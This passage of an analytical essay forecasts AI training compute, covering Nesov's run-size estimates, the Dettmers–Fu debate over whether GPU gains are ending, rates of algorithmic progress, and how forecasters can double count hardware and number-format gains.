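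The 2026 figure looks reasonable, since three months on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at a third of their 8-bit rating would also come to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the assumed 40% is optimistic, because the documented Hopper runs reached less than 20% of that rating and Rubin reached about 18% in MLPerf. At 18%, the 2029 run would shrink from 8 × 10²⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Nesov's forecasts have also fallen. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) expected the Abilene site to allow a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and a $140 billion training system to allow one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. The newer forecasts are a third and two-fifths of those figures, respectively.

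The older post is mainly about what happens when budgets stop growing. The speed of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, and their cost grew 2.35-fold a year in the last two of those years. If cost kept growing at that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more profitable by then. If budgets stopped growing, speed would grow only 1.4-fold a year, as computing gets cheaper, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years. By the same arithmetic, it would take 29 years at 1.3-fold and 16 at 1.6-fold.

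A commenter on the post objected that chip supply would keep growing even if spending didn't. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and hardware improved 1.2-fold, the commenter argued, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, because Nvidia and others would have to accept lower margins to sell the extra chips. A reply argued that lower margins can help only once. Removing all the avoidable margin would cut the cost of a training system by perhaps 60%, which would save 2.8 of the 22 years. The commenter agreed that the gain would happen only once but still expected production to matter, and the thread did not settle how long 1.3-fold growth in production could last.

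### Are hardware gains running out?

All these forecasts assume that chips will keep getting better. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who developed widely used low-precision methods, rejects that assumption. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later generations improved by adding features that each give a one-time gain, such as 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He says going below 4 bits only trades memory savings against speed.

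Dettmers's physical argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the efficiency of moving data to the circuits improves much more slowly, so fast arithmetic is useless without memory to match. He allows that better rack designs still help but expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also holds that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources, and that improving GPUs used to mask this growth. Without those improvements, he expects scaling to become physically infeasible in one or two years.

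Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks today's systems are far from reaching them. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' rated speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the rest. Fu also calls current models a lagging indicator, because labs trained them on old hardware and had not yet used clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

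Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling*. Dettmers again stressed memory movement, and Fu stressed the performance that poor software leaves unused.

Dettmers and Fu disagree partly because Dettmers is asking whether new chips will keep improving, while Fu is asking how much more labs can get from the chips they have. Fu's figure for utilization agrees with the published runs. But better utilization is a one-time gain, because it can't go above 100%. Raising it from 20% to 40% would double delivered compute, which is about as much as two years of hardware gains at 1.4-fold a year.

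Nvidia's recent chips give some support to both Dettmers and Fu. Rubin performs no more 16-bit arithmetic per transistor than the H100, and it gained most of its speed from wider circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, the kind of step Dettmers describes. On most MLPerf tests, it has so far delivered no more training per dollar than the GB300. The evidence for Fu is that Nvidia's software made the GB300 1.27 times as fast in three months, and that OpenAI has since trained Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

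Dettmers's date of 2018 is harder to defend. Some of the 37-fold gain in cost-effectiveness from Nvidia's 2016 chip to the GB300 came before 2018, and some came from Tensor Cores, which are on his list. But Epoch AI's measure, which gives little weight to lower precision alone, still roughly doubled when buyers moved to Blackwell.

Nesov's guess for the next generation is closer to Dettmers's view. He expects a Feynman die to be 1.6 times as fast as a Rubin die in FP8 and to draw 30% more power. Performance per watt would then rise by a factor of 1.23 over about two years, or 11% a year, well below every rate in the table of starting points. If he is right, labs will need to get most of their growth after Rubin from more power or better methods.

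### Algorithmic progress and effective training compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers estimate it by comparing how many operations models from different years needed to get the same score on the same test. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls about 3-fold a year, which means it halves about every seven and a half months.

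A rough check supports that figure. Epoch AI credits larger scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the last decade. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to early 2024. If scale accounted for two-thirds of progress in logarithmic terms, everything else contributed half as much, equivalent to 3.1-fold a year (the square root of 9.5). Training compute for the largest language models has grown more slowly since 2020, at 5-fold a year. At that rate, with 3-fold annual gains in methods, algorithms would account for about 40% of progress.

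If the training compute of frontier models keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, effective training compute grows about 12.6-fold a year (4.2 × 3). Multiplying the two rates wrongly assumes that they are independent.

Labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s, or 4% of its compute, for research experiments in 2024. In his scenario, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for experiments by the end of 2027, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. The share rises because AI systems do much of the research work by then, and the supply of chips limits how many ideas they can test. Dean calls both shares a best guess, and the 2027 share depends on AI progressing as fast as it does in his scenario.

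If compute buys algorithmic progress, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithms too. Another commenter on Nesov's 2025 post guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding chips and staff altogether, the pace of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years. In Nesov's slowdown, training compute goes from growing 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold:

| | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
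|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.55× | 3× | 10.7× |
| Just after | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× |
| A few years later | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.4× |

Halving a 3-fold pace on a logarithmic scale gives the square root of 3, or about 1.7-fold. The last row is somewhat too pessimistic, because compute would still be growing a little. A forecaster who held algorithmic progress at 3-fold would still miss much of the slowdown.

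Some methods also become practical only with new hardware, as in an example from Nesov's forecast of run sizes. A mixture-of-experts model with 8 times as many parameters as it uses per token needs about a third of the compute of a dense model of the same quality, and at 30 times it needs about a sixth. Moving from 8 to 30 would therefore double effective compute. But the 2028 model in his forecast would have 240 trillion parameters, and it would have to fit in a few racks to generate text at a useful speed. He estimates that current Rubin racks can serve at most 83 trillion parameters at that speed, and Kyber racks 442 trillion. If Kyber slips to 2028, as SemiAnalysis reported, the doubling would also come later. Nesov adds that a shortage of training text could cancel part of the gain. The gain would appear in estimates of algorithmic progress as a better method, even though it depends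 on the new rack.

Number formats make the double counting easy to see. A lab that moves from BF16 on the H100 to FP8 on Rubin goes from 1 to 17.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU. Part of that gain comes from the chip and part from the method of training in 8 bits, and there are two consistent ways to divide it:

| Order of the change | Gain from the chip | Gain from the format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip first, then FP8 | 4× | 4.4× | 17.5× |
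| FP8 first, then new chip | 8.8× | 2× | 17.5× |

A forecaster who combines the chip's gain from the second row with the format's gain from the first gets a 38-fold increase, more than twice the true one. Estimates of hardware and algorithmic progress usually come from separate studies, so forecasters can make this error unless they check which format and training method each study held fixed.
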